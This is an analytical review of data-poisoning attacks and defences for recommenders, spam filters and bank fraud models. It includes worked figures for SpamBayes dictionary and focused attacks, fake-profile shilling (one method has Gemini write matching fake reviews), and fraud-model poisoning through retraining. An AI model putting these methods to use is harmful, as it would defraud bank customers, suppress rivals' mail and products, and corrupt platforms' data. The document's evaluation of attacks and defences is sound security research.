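The researchers promoted 20 YouTube videos within three weeks, using one moderately powerful computer. On average, each video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, whose combined views exceeded 600,000. Those other videos already had these views, so the figure indicates the possible audience rather than the number of people who clicked. The researchers also report successful attacks on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

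This is some of the best evidence that false behaviour can change a real recommender, because the researchers tested the attack on real services instead of a simulation. The study dates from 2017, though, so the companies have had years to change their formulas and bot detection. As a defence, Yang, Gong and Cai suggested showing a range of views instead of the exact number, so that the attacker can't calculate how many sessions to send. This defence worked well on synthetic data. But eBay and Amazon already kept item popularity private, and the attack worked there anyway, so hiding the counts probably makes the attack harder rather than preventing it.

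### Attacks published in 2025

Recent papers describe attacks meant to promote an item with fewer fake accounts, or with fake accounts that look more human. They usually measure success by the hit ratio, the share of real users whose top 10 or 20 recommendations include the item, and give the number of fake accounts as a percentage of real ones.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *IndirectAD* that earlier attacks needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of the user base, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. They tried 0.1% and 0.05%. To promote an unappealing book, the attacker finds another book that the chosen readers would easily accept and has the fake accounts buy both. Promoting the easier book takes little effort, and training places the unappealing one near it because the same people seem to buy them together. Mao and colleagues call the easier book a trigger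 item, but "bridge" would be a better word because the attacker doesn't have to present it to the finished model, as they would with a backdoor trigger.

To choose the bridge, they trained a surrogate on half the data, ran one round of optimisation for each candidate and picked the item that was easiest to promote. On Amazon book reviews from about 22,000 users, ten fake accounts put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of targeted readers, and five accounts did so for 0.38%. This hit ratio was zero both without an attack and under the earlier attack they used for comparison.

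These percentages probably represent very few people. The main results for the book data are all multiples of about 0.095%, the share that one person makes up in a group of 1,050. If the group was that size, ten fake accounts reached 12 readers and five reached four. The MovieLens results are harder to interpret because the target already appeared in more than 5% of lists. For one recommender, the hit ratio without poison was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in the other, so it can differ by almost half a percentage point for reasons unrelated to the attack. A single fake account, 0.05% of that dataset, raised the ratio by 0.38 points, less than that difference. Three accounts raised it by 1.16 points, which is more convincing.

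IndirectAD shows that 1% isn't a natural minimum, but it doesn't show that 500 accounts would work on a platform with a million users. Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about commercial platforms, which also have bot detection and checks on the timing of activity.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, added written reviews to the fake ratings. Their system, RAGAN, generates the ratings with a neural network, and a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes a review to match each one. Gemini receives the product's picture, title and description, three real reviews as examples, and an instruction to write in a certain style, such as that of a price-conscious shopper. A surrogate recommender then estimates how well the fake profiles promote the target, a detector estimates how fake they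 look, and the ratings network adjusts based on both estimates.

The attack was very effective against DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses the text of reviews. On Amazon's musical instruments data, fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users, or about seven, raised the share of users with the target in their top ten from zero to 33%, counting only users who hadn't already interacted with it. With fake accounts equal to 3% of users, or about 43, the share rose to 56%.

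RAGAN also beat older attacks on recommenders that use only ratings. At 3%, it reached 63% of users on a factorisation model, compared with 26% for simple random profiles. On LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, the figures were 26% and 6%. Neither model uses review text, so the improvement must come from better-chosen ratings. But the dataset has only 900 products, so a random list of ten would include any given product about 1% of the time. In a shop with millions of products, far more items compete for the same ten places.

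If a recommender uses age, gender and occupation, fake accounts can also need plausible values for them. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, copied these details from real users and trained a network to generate ratings that fit them. They added 50 fake accounts to a MovieLens dataset of 943 users, an increase of about 5%. For the film on which the attack worked best, the share of users with it in their top five recommendations rose from zero to about 60%.

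The attack didn't transfer well to other models. The hit ratio stayed below 0.5% against one neural recommender that gave users' personal details a separate route to the prediction. When Wang and Du removed the details and tried the same profiles on recommenders that use only ratings, the attack failed. They concluded that it works only if the attacker's surrogate handles personal details similarly to the target system. An outside attacker would have to guess correctly how the target handles them.

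### Catching the fake profiles

Lam and Riedl suspected in 2004 that the usual measures of accuracy wouldn't reveal an attack, and figures in *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) support them. Li, Zhou and colleagues attacked LightGCN on three datasets with fake accounts equal to 1% of real ones. A standard measure of recommendation quality, averaged over six kinds of attack, fell by 0.3% on news articles, 0.9% on films and 4% on clothing. An operator watching that measure could easily mistake the first two drops for ordinary variation.

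Detectors therefore look at the accounts, and many search for groups of profiles that resemble each other too closely or rate the same items at the same time. How well they work depends heavily on the attack. A 2015 method, "Catch the Black Sheep", starts from suspicious accounts or actions and spreads the suspicion to others through the items they share. It found between 93% and 97% of the fake accounts in Li, Zhou and colleagues' film tests, but no more than a fifth in the test in which Wang and Du's best attack reached about 60% of users.

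The detector did worse than guessing against IndirectAD. Mao and colleagues measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, but the detector never got above 0.22, which means it usually ranked fake accounts as *less* suspicious than real ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the ranking and get at least 0.78, but would then presumably miss the attacks that the original ranking catches.

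A simpler detector, which scored each account by how often its pairs of items occurred together elsewhere, did better, with an AUC of 0.72. Mao and colleagues could lower the AUC to 0.61 by putting the bridge and the target together in only 30% of the fake accounts, but the hit ratio then fell from 0.74% to 0.40%. A mediocre detector can therefore be useful if avoiding it makes attackers give up half of their gain.

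SemanticShield detects fake accounts using the meaning of the items as well as account behavior. Its first stage uses checks that need little compute to find accounts that are unusually similar to another account or unusually focused on unpopular items. In the second stage, a language model reads the titles and descriptions of all the items in the account's history and assesses whether a real person would have chosen them. Li, Zhou and colleagues first used a large general model, Llama-3-70B, for this stage. They then trained a much smaller model on examples of real and fake accounts, with a heavier penalty for missing a fake account than for flagging a real one.

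The small model found between 98% and 100% of the fake accounts from the six kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged between 0.03% and 0.53% of real users. The large model found 86% to 93% of the fake accounts on average, depending on the dataset. High scores on these attacks aren't surprising, because the training data included examples of all six, but the small model also caught at least 96% of fakes from two attacks it hadn't trained on. One of those two was designed for federated recommenders, which train on users' own devices.

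A false alarm rate of half a percent can affect many real people because it applies to a very large group. The clothing dataset has 10,560 real users and about 106 fake ones. At the average false alarm rate of 0.51%, the detector flags about 54 real users along with nearly all the fakes, so roughly a third of the flagged accounts are real. If a platform had a million real users and only 500 fake accounts, as in IndirectAD's smaller attack setting, the same rates would flag about 5,100 real users and 500 fakes. An operator could still leave all 5,600 out of the training data with little loss, but shouldn't close their accounts on this evidence alone.

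The first stage is probably the easiest part to get around, because SemanticShield treats every account that passes it as genuine. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts from the behaviour of very active real users and penalises fake accounts for being too alike, so it could weaken the similarity check. Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't test SemanticShield against this attack, IndirectAD or RAGAN, so their results don't show how it would perform against them.

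Other forms of false approval leave no fake profile to find. Amazon sellers paid real customers to review their products, and most of those customers' purchases looked normal. The scripts that created joint views on YouTube didn't need accounts. Even when an operator finds false approval, it may not know who paid for it. Bursztein says Google saw countless cases of attackers boosting legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get an innocent person punished, so removing the false records is safer than penalising the item they promote.

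### Clean histories in payment fraud

Payment fraudsters similarly open or buy an account, make small honest purchases for several months, and then make a large fraudulent payment. If the model's inputs include the account's age and its number of undisputed payments, the final charge looks safer than it would have on a new account. These steps alone are evasion rather than poisoning.

The small purchases also enter the training data with the label "legitimate", but the fraudster didn't choose that label. A spammer can create a false record in a second by pressing "not spam" on a pill advertisement. A fraudster who buys $10 of phone credit every week for three months spends $130 to create 13 records, all correctly labeled. To get a false "legitimate" label, the fraudster needs a cardholder to leave a stolen-card payment undisputed. If the large payment at the end leads to a dispute, the next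 retraining will include an example of an old account with a clean history that turned out to be fraudulent.

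## Making the system reject legitimate mail, items and customers

An attacker who wants a spam filter to reject legitimate mail can send it real spam that contains words from that mail. In Cinà and colleagues' imagined case, the rival did this with a supplier's name. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on SpamBayes in 2008, and their result is still cited in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025). They considered attacks by companies trying to hide a competitor's bid, and by spammers who want the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off and see all the spam.

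### How SpamBayes scores words and messages

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token a score from 0 (seen only in legitimate mail) to 1 (seen only in spam). The score compares how common a word is in spam with how common it is in legitimate mail. If a share *s* of the spam messages in the training set contain the word *w*, and a share *h* of the legitimate ones do, the score is

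$$P(w)=\frac{s}{s+h}.$$

Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. A word that appears in 20 legitimate and 2 spam messages has *h* = 0.4% and *s* = 0.04%, so it scores 0.04/0.44, or 0.09. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the operator trains on them as spam. The word now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, so its score becomes

$$\frac{103/5{,}101}{103/5{,}101+20/5{,}000}\approx 0.83.$$

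A word that appears in 200 legitimate and 20 spam messages also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to about 0.37. The attacker needs 19 messages to push the rarer word past 0.5 and 188 for the more common one. A name that has appeared in one legitimate message and no spam goes from 0 to 0.99. The scores of words that the attacker leaves out hardly change.

SpamBayes then smooths the score, because a word seen in only one or two messages is weak evidence. It mixes the raw score with a default value, which counts for more when fewer messages contain the word. If the default is 0.5 and has the weight of one message, the name seen once starts at 0.25 instead of 0. Smoothing gives the name little protection, because after the attack it has appeared in 102 messages and the default barely affects its score.

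To score a whole message, SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and uses up to 150 of the others, starting with those furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests, to measure the evidence for spam and the evidence for legitimate mail. It then subtracts the legitimate measure from the spam measure, adds one, and halves the result to get the message score. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

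Suppose a legitimate message has ten usable words, each with a score of 0.09. The message scores almost exactly 0. If an attack raises the scores of five words to 0.83, the message scores about 0.31 and the filter labels it unsure. If the attack raises nine of them, the message scores 0.97 and goes to the spam folder.

The filter scores each word independently, so a message that lists 90,000 words changes each word's score as much as a normal message containing that word would.

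### Sending a whole dictionary

For the main experiment, Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around the archived mail of the energy company Enron for a 2005 research conference. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, added attack messages with empty headers, and tested the filter on mail not used in training. Depending on the version of the experiment, each attack message contained either all 98,568 words of an English dictionary or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

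With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. This figure seems to include messages marked "unsure", which the researchers considered nearly as harmful as false spam verdicts. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in email. An idealised attack containing every possible token soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

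An attacker can easily send 101 messages to one organisation, but the attack messages contained more text than the 1% rate suggests. At a 2% rate, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original data, so each was about 300 times as long as the average original message.

The length of the Usenet messages probably explains why a later experiment needed so many more messages. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tested an attack on a standard naive Bayes filter, which also treats words as independent evidence, using mail from the same collection. The attack messages were as long as ordinary spam, with words drawn at random according to how often they occur in legitimate mail. The filter's accuracy began to fall rapidly only above 20,000 attack messages, more than the 15,977 genuine messages in the training set. If the attack messages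 averaged about 290 words, as the figures from the SpamBayes experiment suggest, 20,000 of them contained roughly 6 million words, compared with 9 million in the 101 Usenet messages. The two attacks were therefore of similar size when measured in words, although the comparison is rough because the filters aren't identical.

Just after the paper came out, Mason (2008) suggested the obvious response in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. The filter would learn only a limited number of tokens from each message. An attacker can get around this cap by splitting the list across more messages. But if each message can hold only a tenth of the list, the attacker needs 1,010 messages to get every word into 101 of them. That raises the poisoning rate from 1% to about 9%, which makes the attack much easier to notice.

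### Blocking one expected message

A company that wants to block a competitor's bid can guess words the bid will contain, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its employees, and send the buyer spam containing those words rather than a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. The messages can be of ordinary length, and the names are often rare in the buyer's mail, so the filter's scores for them change easily.

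The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who correctly guessed each word in them with a fixed probability. They added 300 attack messages to 5,000 clean ones. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the targets. When the attacker used only 100 messages but guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

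The attack often changed a message's verdict to "unsure" rather than "spam". In a larger test by the same group, at a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words moved about 65% of targets to "unsure" and only 5% to "spam". When the attacker knew every word, 86% went to "spam". An attacker who knows only some of the words therefore depends on the victim's email program to keep unsure mail out of the inbox. Otherwise, the buyer still sees the bid.

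### Rejecting harmful training messages

The paper's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each new message's effect on the filter before the operator accepts it for training. The operator takes a random sample of 20 old messages, trains one small filter on them, and trains a second on the same 20 plus the new message. Both filters then classify another 50 messages with known labels. The operator repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra errors. With so few training messages, one more can have a visible effect, whereas adding one to 10,000 would change almost nothing.

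Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven kinds of dictionary message, with 15 repetitions of each kind. On average, each dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 additional legitimate messages, and each ordinary spam message at most 4.4. A cutoff between these numbers caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

RONI failed against the focused attack because its 50 test messages don't include the bid that the attacker wants to block. A message that ruins the score of a competitor's name can look harmless if no test message mentions that competitor. In the larger test, RONI rejected only a quarter of focused attack messages, even when the attacker knew the whole target. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, and the unoptimised code made training roughly a hundred times slower.

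Miller and colleagues point out that RONI also requires a clean initial training set and enough labelled messages to hold some back for testing. If the original data is already poisoned, the operator would have to compare an enormous number of ways to divide it into clean and poisoned messages.

The paper's second defence adjusts the cutoffs for "spam" and "legitimate" instead of removing messages. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher cutoff might still separate them. The operator trains on half of the data and uses the other half to choose new cutoffs. In the experiment, this stopped the filter from calling any legitimate mail spam. But even at a poisoning rate of 1%, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would still have had to sort through it themselves, which would suit a spammer who wanted people to see the spam.

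### The 2006 debate about "Bayesian poisoning"

People who built spam filters had been arguing about such attacks for years under the name "Bayesian poisoning", after the statistical method behind filters like SpamBayes. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that opinions followed commercial interests, with companies selling other kinds of filter claiming that poisoning worked and makers of Bayesian filters claiming that it didn't.

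He distinguished type I attacks, which try to get spam delivered, from type II attacks, which make the filter treat innocent words as evidence of spam. Many type I attacks are evasion, because they only add innocent words to a spam message to get it past the current filter. The SpamBayes attacks of 2008 are type II, though *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added an attack that delivered spam to the inbox.

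The type II evidence available in 2006 came from Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who in 2004 had added common English words to spam and trained a filter on it. The share of legitimate messages in the spam folder rose from 16% to 33% in one test and from 6% to 16% in another.

Graham-Cumming also tried his own poisoning attack. He sent a filter one-word spam messages, each with a different random word, to dilute the scores of real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

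Two years later, 101 messages were enough to make SpamBayes useless, which made the description "impractical" much less convincing. A size limit or RONI makes the dictionary attack much harder, but neither defence deals well with a short message containing a competitor's name.

Graham-Cumming's review includes Lowd and Meek's 2005 finding that retraining stopped all the evasion attacks they tried, even when the new training data contained the attack messages. Retraining worked because the filter learned to associate the added words with spam. A type II attack does its damage the same way, so retraining, the usual remedy for evasion, can create the false positives that a different attacker wants.

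The review also cites the programmer Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian filters. He argued in 2002 that spammers can't know the words that most strongly mark mail as legitimate, because these differ for each person, such as the names of friends or terms used at work. The experiments partly support him. The filter still classified nearly two-thirds of legitimate mail correctly after the attack with the Usenet list, but almost none after the idealised attack, which included everyone's private vocabulary. But a rival bidder knows some of the buyer's private vocabulary, including the name of the bidder's competitor.

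There was little sign of real attacks. Mason, who had worked on the 2004 experiment, wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use the technique in the four years since. This is decent evidence against widespread dictionary spam, which would have reached many mailboxes, but much weaker evidence against an attack that sends 100 messages to one company's purchasing office, because an outside developer would never see them. Researchers haven't paid much attention to such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls them "quite rare" in the field.

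### Filters with several layers

SpamBayes relied entirely on its learned word scores, which made it useful for experiments but unrepresentative of a modern mail service. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, uses a similar word model as one of many tests. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the points from every rule a message matches and marks the message as spam if the total is high enough. The default threshold is 5.0 points, but the manual that Ubuntu distributes with version 4.0.2 advises internet providers to use a more cautious threshold, such as 8.0 or 10.0.

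In a typical configuration, the word model adds at most 3.7 points to a message's spam score. If an attacker poisons every word of a competitor's bid, the message still needs another 1.3 points from other rules before SpamAssassin blocks it, or 4.3 points at a provider that uses a threshold of 8.0. Many honest messages would still get through. A bid that came from a badly configured server or looked like an advertisement would be more likely to be blocked, because it would already have some points.

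These layers do less to protect the training data. By default, SpamAssassin trains its word model automatically on mail that its other rules have judged, according to the manual for its training tool, *sa-learn*. If those rules recognise the attacker's message as spam, the competitor's name can enter the training data with a "spam" label. The tool skips messages over 500 KB by default. That limit would exclude a list of 90,000 words, which takes up 720 KB at about eight bytes per word, but a focused attack message would be far below it.

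A small training set also makes the attack easier. The manual recommends at least 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and says that using more than about 5,000 doesn't improve accuracy much. In a training set of 2,000 messages, 20 attack messages make up 1%. An administrator who finds them can tell the tool to "forget" them, which reverses their effect on the word scores.

The SpamBayes results apply less directly to large services. Gmail already combined sender reputation with several classifiers in 2018, and a classifier that considers words in context may learn little about ordinary sentences from a long list of vocabulary. The 36% figure therefore can't serve as an estimate for Gmail. The focused attack relies on a more general weakness, since any model can learn to falsely associate a rare name with spam if most of its examples of that name are spam. The effect on a large service's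 filter would depend on how much other evidence it has about the sender.

### Pushing a rival's item down

The equivalent in a recommender is the "nuke" attack, in which fake profiles make an item less likely to be recommended. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a simple version called the love/hate attack, in which each fake profile gives the target the lowest possible rating and some other items the highest. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the other ratings in the system.

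A fake profile's low rating of the target counts for more when the profile rates other items highly. Many recommenders that compare users first subtract each person's average rating, because some people rate everything generously. If a fake profile gives nine items five stars and the target one star, its average is 4.6, and the target is 3.6 stars below it. If it gave the other nine items a more ordinary 3.6 stars each, its average would be 3.34, and the target would be only 2.34 stars below it.

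Attackers can sometimes push an item down a recommendation list by viewing it repeatedly. In the "also viewed" lists that Yang, Gong and Cai attacked, the score was joint views divided by a measure of the items' popularity. Suppose a rival's product has 6,000 views, 120 of them joint with a certain page. If the shop divides joint views by total views, another 6,000 visits to the product but not the page would halve the product's score on that page. If it divides by the square root of total views, the score would fall by 29%. The rival would see its traffic double while its place in the list got worse, and the reason would be very hard to work out from the outside.

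An attacker with enough fake profiles can also promote ten other products above the rival's without rating the rival's product at all. The operator then finds nothing to investigate in that product's own ratings.

### False complaints and direct penalties

Bursztein uses the term "feedback weaponization" for abusing ratings, reports and complaints to harm legitimate users and content. He treats it as a kind of data poisoning and advises operators to expect it wherever they collect feedback. His main example is 4chan's 2017 campaign against CNN's app, though he doesn't report how far the app fell in app store rankings.

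The campaign didn't need a learning system to do damage. If an app store displays an average, false ratings lower it as soon as the store counts them. A product with 40 ratings averaging 4.5 stars drops to 3.8 after ten one-star ratings, while a product with 4,000 ratings drops only to 4.49. Any harm to a trained model comes later and through a different route, as it does in mail and payments:

| False signal | Direct penalty | Effect through training |
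|---|---|---|
| "Spam" reports on a newsletter | The service blocks the sender after too many complaints | The next filter gives the newsletter's usual wording a higher spam score |
| One-star ratings on a rival's product | The displayed average falls | The next recommender predicts lower ratings for the product |
| Disputes over honest purchases | The payment processor penalises the merchant | The next fraud model treats similar purchases as riskier |

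The two effects need different repairs. Deleting false ratings corrects a simple average immediately, but if a model has already learned from them, the operator also has to retrain it or restore an older version. The operator may also have to unblock a sender by hand, even after cleaning the filter's training data.

Bursztein recommends that operators assess whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before it leads to a penalty. This is good advice for penalties, but an operator who follows it could still train the next model on the same false complaints.

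### Getting merchants and customers declined

In payments, a false "fraudulent" label is much easier to produce than a false "legitimate" one. A customer can buy something and then deny having made the purchase. If the bank believes the claim, the legitimate purchase enters the training data labeled as fraud.

A small shop might have 2,000 payments in the training period, four of them disputed. If a rival arranges 40 more purchases and disputes them all, the shop's dispute rate rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%, and its payment processor may penalize it before any model is retrained. In the data the bank later uses for retraining, fraud at the shop appears about eleven times as common as before. The same 40 disputes would be too few to notice among ten million payments across the whole bank.

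The rival could also use stolen cards at the shop. The bank would correctly label those payments as fraud, just as a mail operator correctly labels spam that contains a competitor's name. If the payments matched the amounts, devices and delivery areas of the shop's usual customers, the model might learn to treat those customers as risky too. These cases are hypothetical, and how many honest payments a real model would decline depends on how much weight it gives the merchant compared with the other information about the card.

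Once a fraud model starts declining honest customers, its mistakes can persist because the bank can't see whether a declined payment would have been disputed. The bank collects fewer examples of legitimate payments from an affected shop, while the old disputes remain in the training set. The bank can correct these mistakes by approving a small random sample of the payments the model would have declined and waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute, but some of those payments will be real fraud.

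## Shifting a fraud model slowly through retraining

When a fraud model approves a stolen payment and nobody reports it, the bank records the payment as legitimate and trains the next model on it as an example of honest behaviour. A fraudster with no direct control over labels can therefore still add false ones to the training data by committing frauds that the current model misses. Each such fraud evades the current model and also becomes a poisoning attack when the bank retrains.

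A very simple fraud model might look at past transfers within €200 of a new one and block the new one if more than 20% of them were labelled fraud. Between €700 and €1,100 the bank has 40 past transfers, 10 of them labelled fraud, so the model blocks a transfer of €900. Fraud is rarer among smaller amounts, so a fraudster gets 15 transfers of €750 through. At retraining, the range holds 55 transfers, of which 25 are fraud but only 10, or 18%, are labelled as fraud, so the model now allows a €900 transfer.

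Unlike fake accounts, this kind of poisoning pays for itself, because the fraudster keeps the money from every fraudulent payment that gets through, even if the retrained model is no worse than the previous one.

A missed fraud can also make the next one harder to detect before the model is retrained. Fraud models usually compare a payment with the customer's past activity, such as the total sent in the last two weeks. Once the bank has recorded a €750 theft as a normal transfer, another large transfer looks less unusual for that customer.

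### An attack on an Italian bank's data

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, which they believed was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. They used 475,767 transfers made by 58,508 customers of an Italian bank between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but real frauds were scarce, so they added roughly 4,200 synthetic ones, which brought fraud to about 1% of the data.

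The simulated attacker picks thirty customers and uses malware to watch their transfers and make new ones in their names. The attacker chooses the number, size and timing of the thefts but not their labels. If the detector flags one theft, the bank freezes that customer's account and the attacker can no longer steal from that customer.

The attacker first tests each planned theft on a surrogate model trained on older data from the same bank. If the surrogate flags the theft, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the sum is too small to be worth stealing. With limited knowledge of the bank's system, the attacker discarded about nine in ten planned thefts. The bank's detector approved between 49% and 83% of the thefts the attacker sent.

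After the bank retrains its model, the attacker attempts larger fraudulent transactions. A "greedy" attacker planned to raise the amounts by 175% at a time and a "conservative" one by 75%, each up to a cap, with a "medium" strategy in between. The bank retrained every one or two weeks over a simulated two months.

Paladini and colleagues modeled attackers with three levels of knowledge. A black-box attacker knows only some of the victims' past transfers. A gray-box attacker also knows which features the detector uses and when the bank retrains it. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and can make an exact copy of the detector. The researchers consider the white-box setting hardly achievable in practice and use it to estimate the worst case.

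They attacked six detectors. Two, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), separate fraud from honest transfers with a weighted sum of the features. A random forest and XGBoost combine many small decision trees. The fifth was a small neural network, and the sixth was an "active learning" system that paired the random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns what normal transfers look like and flags unusual ones.

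### What the attacker stole

With black-box or gray-box knowledge, the attacker stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim, depending on the detector and the strategy. The detector eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, but often too late to prevent large losses. With full knowledge, the attacker was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

Each average comes from only three simulations, with ninety victims in total, so small differences between settings may be chance. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule, for instance, didn't consistently help the greedy attacker, whose takings rose from €238,913 to €371,697 against logistic regression but fell from €264,530 to €190,480 against XGBoost.

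The random forest and the active learning system lost the least money. But they also had the highest false alarm rates to begin with, wrongly flagging 7.3% and 9.4% of legitimate transfers, compared with 4.4% to 5.0% for the other four detectors. A bank that accepted as many false alarms from an SVM might also have lost less money, so the results don't establish that random forests are inherently safer.

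Very little of the data was poisoned. The paper's tables list poisoning rates under a heading of 10<sup>−4</sup>, so an entry of "135.20%" means 0.0135%, or about 64 of the 475,767 transfers. The amount stolen confirms this reading. That attack took €62,549, or about €970 per theft. A rate of 1.35% would have meant about 6,400 thefts from thirty people, averaging less than €10 each.

On this reading, the poisoning rate was 0.011% to 0.024% (55 to 114 thefts) with limited knowledge and 0.021% to 0.043% with full knowledge. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used about fifty times as much poison as a share of the data, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because frauds are so rare. The 55 to 114 missed thefts equal 1.1% to 2.4% of the roughly 4,850 labelled frauds in the bank's data.

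### Poisoning or plain evasion?

Paladini and colleagues conclude that the detectors became accustomed to the attacker's behaviour, but their experiments don't isolate that effect. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the amount stolen each week grew by 21% to 128% on average. However, the attacker had planned to steal more each round, and the first thefts had already altered the victims' payment histories. The amount could have grown for these two reasons even if the bank had never retrained its model.

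A direct test of the poisoning's effect would compare two copies of the detector under the same attack. The bank would retrain both on the same schedule, but leave the missed frauds out of one copy's training data. Any difference in the amount stolen would then come from the poisoned training. Paladini and colleagues report no such comparison.

In their comparison of retraining schedules, weekly and two-weekly retraining gave broadly similar results. This is some indirect evidence that retraining wasn't the main source of the gain, because its frequency would probably have mattered if it were. The neural network was the main exception. Against a fully informed attacker, losses with the neural network were €728,843 to €913,697 under weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 under two-weekly retraining. This difference isn't clean evidence of poisoning, because a weekly schedule also gives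 the attacker more rounds in which to raise the amounts.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that fraudsters can poison a payment model. They argue that production systems process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough of their own. But they also note that retraining can give recent data much more influence, which would make poisoning easier.

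The Italian experiment did weight recent data more heavily. A transfer *t* hours old had the weight

$$w=e^{-t/4380},$$

so one from two weeks ago counted for 93% as much as a new one, and one from six months ago for 37%. The weighting helps the attacker, though probably not enough for a hundred thefts to change how a model treats every customer. They might change how it treats a narrow group of payments that contained few examples before.

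Poisoning over many rounds has worked in at least one artificial setting. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues on synthetic two-dimensional data. The attacker added a few malicious records before each update. The error rate was 0% in round 1, 0.21% in round 5 and 0.73% in round 10, then reached 30% by round 15. An operator who compared each model only with the previous one might have noticed nothing for ten rounds. Real payment data has far more features and honest records, so we can't use these numbers to predict how long a bank would have before its error rate jumped.

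For banks, the Italian study is good evidence that a patient thief can get past several kinds of detector for weeks, but much weaker evidence that retraining makes the losses larger.

### Two months without a complaint

The study also assumes that a victim is safe only once the detector flags a theft, and that customers never phone the bank, even after losing thousands of euros. Paladini and colleagues defend this by saying that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. That may be true of routine checks, but a customer's complaint can also start a review.

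Complaints would hurt this attacker badly because the largest thefts come last. If the amount stolen grew by 80% each week, the last two of eight weeks would account for about 70% of the total. A customer who checked their account and complained after six weeks would prevent most of the loss. If the bank then relabelled the earlier thefts as fraud, it would also remove the poison from the next training set.

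The attacker in the study also has advantages that are hard to get. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on evading card-fraud detectors, calls malware on the victim's device a much stronger assumption than a cloned or stolen card, and argues that it limits how many criminals could attack this way. The surrogate's training data came from the same bank, and most criminals don't have such data. *FRAUD-RLA* notes that data from another institution can also work if the payment patterns are similar enough, but Paladini and colleagues didn't test that.

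### Why outlier filters fail, and what worked better

A common defence against poisoning is to remove unusual records before training. Few poisoned records look unusual here, because the attacker chooses amounts and times that resemble the victim's normal behaviour. Paladini and colleagues tried two such filters, one based on an autoencoder and one on distances between transfers. In the black-box tests, the attacker's average takings ranged from 19% lower to 46% higher than without a filter. The researchers attributed this variation to which victims the attacker happened to pick.

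*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that predict a number instead of a category. Three established defences, including one that discards the records that fit the model worst, protected poorly against poison designed to be inconspicuous. The tests didn't use fraud data, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to one bank.

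Paladini and colleagues' own defence focuses on details the thief can't easily imitate. The bank makes artificial frauds from randomly chosen legitimate transfers, keeping the amount and time but changing details such as the recipient's account, the IP address and the session. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer to a Spanish account, over a different network and without confirmation by text message. The bank runs these artificial frauds through its detector and keeps the ones it doesn't flag. It then replaces the original transfers in the training set with these frauds, labels them as fraud and retrains the detector.

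The table shows the range of average takings, in thousands of euros, across the three attack strategies with retraining every two weeks. "Limited knowledge" covers the black-box and gray-box settings.

| Detector | Limited knowledge | Limited knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 188–388 | 29–124 | 362–871 | 231–361 |
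| SVM | 187–350 | 1–96 | 836–1,029 | 162–308 |
| Neural network | 218–310 | 22–164 | 461–555 | 227–378 |
| Random forest | 42–105 | 0–30 | 265–347 | 65–127 |
| XGBoost | 117–265 | 0–3 | 363–468 | 76–146 |
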